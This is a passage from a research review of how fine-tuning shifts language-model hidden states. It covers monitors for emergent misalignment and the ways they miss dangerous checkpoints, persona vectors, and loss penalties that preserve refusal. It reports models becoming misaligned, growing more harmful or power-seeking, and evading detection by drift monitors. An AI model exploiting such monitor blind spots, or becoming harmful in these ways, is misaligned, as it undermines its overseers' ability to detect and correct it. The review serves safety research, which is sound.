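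Training on the safe answers still moved the hidden states a long way. The drift in the seven traits was 72% as large as after reckless training in Llama and 65% as large in Qwen. Relative to the length of its hidden states, Llama drifted further during safe training than Mistral or Gemma did during reckless training. A drift threshold that suits one model could therefore fail badly in another.

The random forests did fairly well on this test, missing 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagging 0.9% of safe ones. They did worse on Qwen, missing four of its eight dangerous checkpoints, though all the missed checkpoints were close to the 6% line. Because the prompts were identical, the monitor must have responded to the answers the models learned to give.

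*Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) also reports that ordinary benign training moved hidden states further than some training that restored harmful behaviour, so more overall drift did not always mean more harmful behaviour.

### What the monitor needs to have seen

Two of the three held-out datasets resembled the calibration data. The subtle misinformation dataset, for example, includes medical advice, and the monitors had been calibrated on bad medical advice. When Nghiem and colleagues left the bad medical advice dataset out of calibration and tested on it instead, the monitors missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma.

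Similar subject matter isn't strictly necessary, however. In another test, the researchers removed all three advice datasets from calibration but kept extreme sports, and the monitors missed only 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints in the advice data. When extreme sports was removed too, they missed 68%. The remaining data then contained no dangerous checkpoints for Qwen and Gemma. A random forest predicts by averaging rates in its calibration data, so if none of those rates is above 6%, its predictions can't be either. The monitor therefore needs examples of the model behaving badly, which a developer whose training data are harmless may not have.

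Changing the training method also causes problems. With LoRA, drift along the main axis built up over about 60 steps. With full fine-tuning, it had levelled off by step 10, the first checkpoint after the start, so it couldn't be used after that to track how far misalignment had progressed. The monitors calibrated on LoRA runs still ranked fully fine-tuned checkpoints well (AUROC 0.93) but missed about 22% of the dangerous ones. A lower threshold would have cut this to 9%, but finding it required behavioural labels from the fully fine-tuned runs.

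Longer training can cause false alarms. In 626-step runs on Alpaca, a harmless instruction dataset, an alarm based only on the main axis flagged about 69% of checkpoints. Adding the number of training steps as an input reduced false alarms to 0–3%, depending on the model.

The monitors transferred unpredictably to other models. Those calibrated on the four smaller models missed no dangerous checkpoints in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. In Qwen 14B, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint, but recalibrating it on that model's own runs cut the miss rate to 16.4%. The standard monitor also never raised an alarm in models that were already misaligned when training began, presumably because it measures only movement from the starting point.

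### What a trait label means

A monitor based on an honesty direction doesn't necessarily measure honesty. Monitoring the honesty direction alone missed only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints in the main test. Monitoring harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking together missed 29%, including every dangerous checkpoint in Llama, although these traits seem at least as relevant to bad advice as honesty does. The traits that mattered most also varied almost at random between models. Nghiem and colleagues advise treating the seven directions as a joint coordinate system, not as separate measures of behaviour.

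Paraphrasing the system prompts with GPT-4.1 barely changed the AUROC, but it raised the share of missed checkpoints from 1.8% to 8.8% at the same threshold.

Labels from graded answers also have problems. Rao and colleagues found that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, such as answer length, and they doubt that it has a stable internal signature. The monitoring results are some evidence that it does, at least across several datasets and random seeds. All 36 final checkpoints kept the same dangerous or safe label when Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4o as the judge, but changing the judge can't show whether the training data is biased.

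### How far apart a model keeps two behaviours

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between hidden states and behaviour after ordinary training on maths and programming. They fully fine-tuned four instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) using either SFT or reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers (RLVR). They then tested 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy and power-seeking.

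Ignoring direction, SFT changed the scores by 5.0 percentage points on average and RLVR by 1.5. SFT's effects ranged from a fall of 26 points to a rise of 18. SFT improved scores about as often as it worsened them, so its average change would have been near zero if gains and losses had been allowed to cancel.

For seven of the behaviours, the researchers collected pairs of contrasting examples, such as a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic reply. They measured how far apart the model kept the two groups of hidden states after training, compared with before:

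$$\text{separation ratio} = \frac{\|\mu_{\text{pos}} - \mu_{\text{neg}}\|_{\text{after}}}{\|\mu_{\text{pos}} - \mu_{\text{neg}}\|_{\text{before}}}$$

A ratio below 1 means the two groups have moved closer together. SFT lowered the ratio for several behaviours, including refusal and power-seeking, while RLVR left it nearly unchanged.

| Behaviour | Correlation between separation ratio and change in behaviour |
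|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 |
| Refusal | +0.81 |
| Self-awareness | +0.81 |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 |
| Stereotyping | +0.69 |
| Corrigibility | +0.65 |
| Coordination with other AI systems | +0.57 |

All seven correlations are significant after correction for multiple tests. Their signs differ because the ratio compares lengths, which don't show the direction of a change in behaviour. If a model stops distinguishing power-seeking choices from neutral ones, it might choose either kind more often. Someone using the ratio to predict behaviour would first need behavioural results to learn whether the correlation is positive or negative.

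The correlations may also largely reflect the difference between the two training methods. The widths of the confidence intervals imply about 20 models per behaviour. Suppose ten are RLVR models with almost no change in either quantity, and ten are SFT models with a large change in both. The overall correlation would be strong even if the SFT models with the lowest ratios behaved no worse than the other SFT models. Separate correlations for each method would show whether this is so. Each combination of model, task and method was also trained only once, and Cao and colleagues found that changing only the random seed typically moves compliance with harmful requests by 5 points.

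Elcock and colleagues also added a penalty during SFT on the divergence between the new and old next-token distributions, and varied its strength. In two of the models, the strongest penalty cut the average change in behaviour from 4.7 to 2.3 points. The penalty reduced both good and bad changes. The separation ratios also moved back towards 1. In one model, the ratio for refusal was 0.87 with a weak penalty and 0.92 with stronger ones.

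In the same study, how far the hidden states had moved from the original model's did not predict how sycophantic the model was. During SFT, sycophancy first increased and then fell partway back to its original level, while the hidden states kept moving away from where they had started.

### Opposite traits, similar drift

Fine-tuning on almost anything may shift a model's representations partly in the same direction. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, fine-tuned 24 copies of the base model Qwen3-8B, each to show more of one trait. They measured each copy's average shift in hidden states at layer 31 on 50 neutral prompts. One shared axis made up about 52% of the length of each shift, which alone would give two otherwise unrelated shifts a cosine similarity of about 0.27. The cosine similarities for all 276 pairs of models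 were positive, from 0.09 to 0.84.

The researchers then removed the shared axis and looked at pairs of traits that should be opposites, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources. The shifts for these pairs were no more opposed than those for random pairs. Two models can therefore behave in contrasting ways even when their hidden states have not moved in opposite directions.

This is evidence against inferring behaviour from the raw direction of drift, though the test of opposites is indirect. Hunter and colleagues identified the opposites from a statistical grouping of behaviours, and some pairs, such as self-preservation and effort, aren't obviously opposed. A more direct test would train one model to strengthen a trait and another to weaken the same trait.

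In their main experiments, which used newer models, behaviour itself was a useful predictor of how SFT on one trait would affect the others. The best predictor was the effect of the same training on other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Predictions based on instructing the model to show the trait through a system prompt, without any fine-tuning, reached 0.58.

The evidence is even weaker for shape measures such as barcodes. Malhotra and colleagues could use 41 barcode statistics to tell their runs apart, but refusal stayed flat, so the result doesn't show that these statistics predict behaviour. Lower local dimension accompanied better performance in other tasks, but those tasks were unrelated to safety. So far, the best predictor of safety-related behaviour is a combination of several labelled directions, with a threshold set using known good and bad examples. Drift size can help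 rank checkpoints of one model trained in one way.

### Does the drift cause the behaviour?

A monitor can be accurate even if the change in representation it measures is a side effect of training. To show that the change causes the behaviour, researchers have to produce the same change without the training and see whether the behaviour appears.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) comes closest to this. It describes measuring the average change that fine-tuning had made to the last-token hidden states of the training prompts, separately at every layer:

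$$s^\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(h_i'^{\,\ell} - h_i^{\,\ell}\big)$$

Adding these shifts to the hidden states for different questions made answers misaligned significantly more often than adding a random vector did. The average drift from fine-tuning can therefore cause misalignment, even though nobody chose its direction to represent a trait. As with projected drift, a vector drawn from the directions in which hidden states normally vary would be a fairer comparison than a purely random one.

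Such interventions are also part of the evidence for persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed in 2025 to monitor and predict changes of character during fine-tuning. A persona vector is the average hidden state for answers that show a trait minus the average for answers that don't. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), adding the "evil" direction induces misalignment and subtracting it suppresses misalignment. The paper argues that some fine-tuning works in the same way. If training adds a constant vector $b$ to every hidden state, and $b = \alpha v$ for a persona vector $v$, then the training is equivalent to steering the model along $v$ with strength $\alpha$.

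Real fine-tuning only partly fits this description. Narrowly trained models do have a constant shift that carries information about their training data, but most training also changes the representations of different prompts in different ways. In the monitoring comparison, the persona vector had a 25.5% false alarm rate, which shows that some models move along the evil direction without having become misaligned, at least not yet.

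Such a direction would be of little use as a fixed reference if SFT changed its role. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence that it does not, since persona vectors from early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B could still steer the final instruction-tuned model. SFT affected the traits unevenly, and DPO caused most of the suppression of personas. SFT also appeared to boost the "evil" trait, but this was probably because the vector is easier to extract from an instruction-tuned model.

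An experiment on weights supports the view that direction matters more than size. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) examines models that became less safe after benign fine-tuning, as judged by an automatic safety classifier. The fine-tuning update raised the rate of unsafe answers by 14.1 percentage points. Two random updates, each as large as the real one in every part of the network, changed the rate by +0.3 and −0.3 points, neither distinguishable from zero. Weight changes of equal size can move the hidden states by different amounts, so the experiment doesn't show how a random drift in the hidden states of the same size would affect safety.

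Malhotra and colleagues observed their models without intervening, so their study provides no comparable evidence for topology. An intervention on topology would also be harder to design than one on a direction. A direction can be added to a hidden state, but many different movements of 250 points produce the same change in a barcode, and those movements could affect the model's answers quite differently.

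A direction with a proven effect on behaviour can lose that effect during later training. For example, after Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Llama on new refusals, the model hardly depended on its refusal direction any more. A monitor reading that direction would still have produced plausible numbers. Only repeating the intervention on the fine-tuned model revealed the change.

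## What happens when training is made to preserve or shape the geometry?

Penalties that stop hidden states from moving along refusal-related directions have mostly left models safer after later fine-tuning. This is some evidence that such movement helps cause the loss of refusal, but the main experiments didn't compare these penalties with equally strong ones on unrelated directions. A training loss built on persistent homology has also improved chat models, though topology seems to account for only a small part of the gain.

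Steering experiments add a shift to a model's hidden states to test whether it is enough to produce a behaviour. Blocking the shift during training tests whether the behaviour depends on it or whether the shift is only a by-product of learning. Researchers can block it with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \times (\text{unwanted movement})$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes training accept a worse fit to the examples in exchange for less movement.

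### Pulling answers along topological bridges

Pan, Xu and Peng (2026), in *Topology-Enhanced Alignment for Large Language Models*, used persistent homology to shape hidden states rather than preserve them. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on UltraChat, a dataset of conversations, and added a term called Trajectory Topology Loss. For a batch of $B$ examples, they compute it as follows:

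1. Average the final-layer hidden states over each prompt's tokens, which gives $B$ prompt points.
2. Average the input embeddings of each example answer's tokens, which gives $B$ answer points. (Input embeddings are the vectors that enter the first layer.)
3. Put all $2B$ points into one cloud and compute H0, recording each edge that joins two separate components. These $2B-1$ edges form a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects all the points.
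4. Keep only the edges between a prompt and an answer, which the researchers call bridges.
5. For each bridge from prompt $p$ to answer $a$, compare its direction with the direction from $p$ to $m_p$, the average final-layer state over the tokens of that prompt's own answer.

The loss is lower when the two directions agree:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{topo}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{(p,a)\in\mathcal{B}} \big[1 - \cos(a - p,\; m_p - p)\big]$$

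Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of bridges, and the default weight $\lambda$ is 0.2.

For example, suppose two prompts lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and their answers lie at 3 and 4, respectively. The tree joins the two prompts, the two answers, and the prompt at 1 to the answer at 3. The only bridge between prompts and answers therefore links the second prompt to the first prompt's answer, and the first prompt gets no target.

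The researchers therefore use H0 only to choose which prompts get a target and which answer to pair with each prompt. The loss doesn't reward any particular barcode, and the researchers don't compare barcodes before and after training. Their results can't show whether the topological changes that Malhotra and colleagues observed affect behaviour.

Pan, Xu and Peng also tried simpler ways to choose pairs, so we can judge from their results whether the tree is a good way to do it. The reward score comes from a model trained on human preferences, and the win rate is against ordinary SFT.

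| How the loss pairs prompts with answers | Reward score | Win rate | Instructions followed | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra loss | 64.2 | – | 68.5% | 0.45 |
| Random answer | 64.6 | 50.8% | 68.9% | 0.44 |
| The prompt's own answer | 66.1 | 53.2% | 69.8% | 0.41 |
| Nearest answer | 66.8 | 55.6% | 70.5% | 0.40 |
| Topological bridges | 67.8 | 58.4% | 71.8% | 0.38 |

The random-pair control shows that an extra cosine term does little by itself. Choosing the nearest answer, which needs no topology, achieves 2.6 points of the 3.6-point gain in reward score. The tree adds the other 1.0 point, about as much as the score falls when the weight $\lambda$ is halved (1.3 points) or doubled (0.9 points). The paper doesn't report whether the weight was tuned separately for each alternative. It also reports only one training run per setting, and its significance tests resample only the prompts,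 so they don't account for differences between runs.

Another weakness of the construction is that the loss may act on only one prompt in the whole batch. The prompt points come from the last layer and the answer points from the input, and vectors at these two places can differ greatly in size. If the prompts and answers form two well-separated groups, the tree joins them with only one edge, or bridge, and the loss acts only on the prompt at that edge. The researchers describe counting the bridges but give no counts.

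### A preference loss that mostly leaves topology out

The second method, Topological Preference Optimization, adds a term to DPO on HH-RLHF. The researchers sorted the prompts into 50 topics and had a language model name each one. For every topic, they embedded phrases such as "a helpful, harmless, high-quality answer about" the topic and subtracted the embeddings of matching phrases about bad answers. The result is a topic vector $u_t$. The loss compares it with the difference between the average hidden states of the preferred and rejected answers, after normalising each:

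$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TPO}} = 1 - \cos(h^{\text{preferred}} - h^{\text{rejected}},\; P u_t)$$

$P$ is a matrix that translates between the two embedding spaces, and it learns along with the model.

Despite the name, this default version uses no persistent homology. It raised the share of harmless answers from 90.2% to 93.5% and the score on RewardBench, a test of preference judgements, from 84.5 to 87.2. A variant that does use H0, to pair rejected answers with preferred ones, reached 94.1% and 87.4, so nearly all of the gain came without topology.

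The topic vectors may not work as intended either. If the 50 vectors are linearly independent, a trainable $P$ can send each of them to any direction. The loss could then fall because all the improvements within a topic point the same way, regardless of what the topic phrases mean. A single learned direction for all topics reached 85.8 on RewardBench, so separate topics probably help. Training with random topic vectors would show whether the meaning of the phrases also helps.

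### Holding the refusal direction in place

The remaining methods start from a model that already refuses and try to keep it that way while it learns something else. The simplest, from *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, penalises any change in a hidden state's projection onto the original refusal direction $r_\ell$, at every layer $\ell$ and answer token $j$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha \sum_{\ell,\,j} \big| r_\ell \cdot (h'_{\ell j} - h_{\ell j}) \big|$$

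The researchers trained three chat models for ten epochs on reasoning problems and general dialogue. They tried a mild penalty ($\alpha$ of 0.1 or 0.2) throughout training and a strong one ($\alpha$ of 1 or 2) only at the start, where they had seen the direction turn fastest. The table shows the average success rate of harmful requests and jailbreaks.

| Model | Before training | No penalty | Mild penalty throughout | Strong penalty early |
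|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 28.8% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% |

Accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within 0.6 points of the accuracy reached without a penalty. The penalty kept the refusal direction closer to its original position, as intended. The advantage of the early penalty fits the evidence that hidden states change fastest at the start of training. However, the early penalty was about ten times as strong and needed longer training, so its timing may not explain the advantage.

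### RefusalGuard

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect several refusal directions at once. They leave the model's weights frozen and train small modules that edit its hidden states at chosen layers, a method called representation fine-tuning (ReFT). Each edit turns a state $h$ into $\tilde h$. Before training, they find a few perpendicular directions that span the model's refusal cone and put them in the columns of a matrix $B$. The penalty is the squared length of the part of the edit that lies along those directions:

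$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\,\big\| BB^\top(\tilde h - h) \big\|^2$$

Training can use the rest of the edit for the new task. The table compares RefusalGuard with ordinary LoRA after training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless data. The ranges for harmful compliance cover results on three sets of harmful requests.

| Training data | Harmful compliance, LoRA | Harmful compliance, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
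|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 34–39% | 3.5–5.0% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 33–38% | 4.0–5.2% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| OpenOrca (instructions) | 34.5–39.5% | 4.8–5.5% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

This comparison changes both the penalty and the type of edit, since LoRA edits weights and RefusalGuard edits hidden states. Varying the penalty weight $\lambda$ isolates the penalty's effect better, because $\lambda = 0$ is plain ReFT. At $\lambda = 0$, harmful compliance was 41% and the utility score was 78.1%. Compliance fell to 12% at $\lambda = 0.1$ and to 7%, the original model's level, at $\lambda = 0.5$. Utility fell to 77.2% and then to 74.9%.

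Both compliance and the movement of the refusal subspace fell with every increase in the penalty strength $\lambda$. Because nothing else varied, this is the best evidence among these studies that the movement matters. The lowest compliance rate in this sweep is 7%, but the table of main results has rates of 3.5–5.5% for the same model, so the two must come from different set-ups.

### A penalty for reasoning training

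Training on reasoning examples with no harmful content can also weaken refusal. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which they trained on 10,000 worked solutions in maths, code and general reasoning. They didn't find the effect in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, in Gemma 3 4B or in Ministral 3 3B.

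To find a safety direction $s_\ell$ at each layer, they paired 520 harmful requests with one fixed refusal and with a compliant opening, and averaged the difference in hidden states. The penalty is the squared movement along that direction, averaged over a chosen set of layers $M$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\gamma}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M} \big((h'_\ell - h_\ell)\cdot s_\ell\big)^2$$

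They chose the layers by computing $1 - \text{CKA}$ between the original and fine-tuned models, once for harmful prompts and once for harmless ones. They first targeted the layers where the representations of harmful prompts had changed much more than those of harmless prompts, which were layers 15–19 in the 7B model and 20–26 in the 3B model. The 3B model needed a wider range, 19–32.

| | 3B: original | 3B: SFT | 3B: with penalty | 7B: original | 7B: SFT | 7B: with penalty |
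|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 10.0% | 20.3% | 10.0% | 13.3% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| SafetyBench (safety knowledge) | 69.1% | 57.9% | 69.6% | 79.5% | 76.5% | 79.4% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 29.7% | 28.6% | 25.9% | 33.3% | 35.7% | 31.3% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 4.2% | 5.8% | 3.8% | 10.4% | 10.8% | 15.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.4% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 10.4% | 7.5% | 9.6% |

The safety scores returned to about their original level. The reasoning scores are a weak test of how much the penalty harms reasoning, because SFT had barely improved them. With the penalty, the 3B model scored close to 25% on GPQA, the score expected from guessing.

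The 3B model's recovery is also less impressive than it looks. Of its answers to 300 harmful prompts, 270 counted as refusals, but 181 of those were repetitive loops of reasoning that eventually refused or hit the length limit, and 56 of the loops contained some harmful content. The judge saw only the text outside the reasoning, which may be why those 56 counted as refusals. There is no similar breakdown of answers for SFT without the penalty, so we can't tell how much the penalty contributed to the looping.

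In the 7B model, the penalty seems to have worked by restoring the model's pre-SFT style of answering. SFT led the model to write out its reasoning first on 60% of the harmful prompts, and the penalty cut this to 18%. When the model wrote out its reasoning, about 40% of its answers were harmful, with or without the penalty.

### Less movement, but not always more safety

In these experiments, further reducing movement along the safety direction often didn't make a model safer, although it should if that movement causes harmful answers. When Zhu, Zhao and colleagues penalised this movement in layers 20–26 of the 3B model, it fell to nearly zero there, but 18.7% of answers were still harmful. Movement in the later layers remained as large as before. The researchers call this displacement compensation and take it as a reason to penalise more layers.

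In the 7B model, by contrast, penalising layers 15–19 also removed 99% of the average movement in layers 20–24. Much of the movement in those later layers had evidently carried over from the earlier ones. Yet extending the penalty to layer 23 raised the rate of harmful answers from 11.3% to 19.3%, even though movement in layers 15–23 was almost zero. Movement grew in layer 24 but halved in the last three layers. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the wider penalty interfered with ordinary learning and pushed the change into layer 24. They may be right, but the result still means that the size of the movement along this direction doesn't predict safety on its own.

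The harmful share also varied unevenly with the strength of the penalty. As $\gamma$ rose from 0.01 to 5 in the 3B model, the share was 7.7%, 10.3%, 18.0%, 10.0%, 9.3% and 13.3%, so the weakest penalty did best on this measure. Rerunning the judge changed such rates by about half a percentage point, so judging errors can't explain the swings. Differences between training runs might explain them, since each setting was trained only once.

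The link between movement and harm on individual prompts is also hard to interpret. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues report positive rank correlations of 0.475 and 0.277 between movement along the safety direction and the change in an answer's harmfulness. Positive movement is towards refusal, so the correlations support their account only if they calculated the change as the old harmfulness score minus the new one, and they don't specify the order.

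### Would any penalty have helped?

A penalty on one direction might preserve safety only because it keeps the model close to its starting point. Fine-tuning that changes a safe model less will usually leave more of its safety intact, whichever direction the penalty applies to.

A general constraint on training can be enough to preserve refusal. In the distillation runs by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, no term in the loss targeted the refusal direction, yet the direction barely moved and harmful compliance didn't rise above its original level. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models (2026)* describes another broad constraint, which projects each weight update $\Delta W$ so that $\Delta W X \approx 0$, where $X$ holds a layer's inputs on harmful prompts. This keeps all of the layer's outputs on those prompts nearly unchanged, so it can't show which part of the representation matters.

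Separating the two explanations requires a control penalty on directions unrelated to refusal. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) includes a similar control for removing directions while a model runs. Removing up to ten random directions left refusal unchanged in Qwen3 8B and 14B, but in Qwen3 1.7B it raised the success rate of harmful requests from 22% to 45%. Researchers therefore can't assume that an arbitrary intervention has a small effect. Neither Asif and Amiri nor Zhu, Zhao and colleagues report a random-direction control for their training penalties.

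As with projected drift, random directions would be too weak a control. RefusalGuard's analysis of Llama uses four refusal directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Four random directions would capture about 3% of the length of a typical movement. By the end of training without the penalty, the refusal directions captured 46% of the hidden-state change implied by the task gradient. With the same $\lambda$, a penalty on random directions would restrain almost no movement, so it would probably fail to preserve refusal even if the refusal directions had no special role. A fairer control would use four directions that don't affect refusal but along which training moves the states just as far.

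Reporting the total movement would also help. If 46% of the accumulated drift also lay along the refusal directions, removing only that part would shorten the drift by just 11%, since $\sqrt{1 - 0.46^2} \approx 0.89$. A much larger reduction would suggest that the penalty had restrained learning in general. The small loss of utility at $\lambda = 0.1$ is some evidence that the effect was specific, but a model can learn a task about equally well with very different amounts of movement.

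*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes a matched control for layers. When the training data contained only a few harmful examples, freezing the layers where refusal had been located preserved it better than freezing the same number of other layers. Neither method preserved refusal under heavier harmful training.

The penalty experiments therefore strengthen the correlational evidence but don't settle the cause. In the $\lambda$ sweep, compliance changed when researchers deliberately changed the geometry. If the geometry were only a by-product, that would happen only if the penalty also altered something else that affects compliance. Training on new refusals can also keep a model safe, so even if the effect is specific to the geometry, it shows only that preserving the old refusal mechanism is one way to do so.
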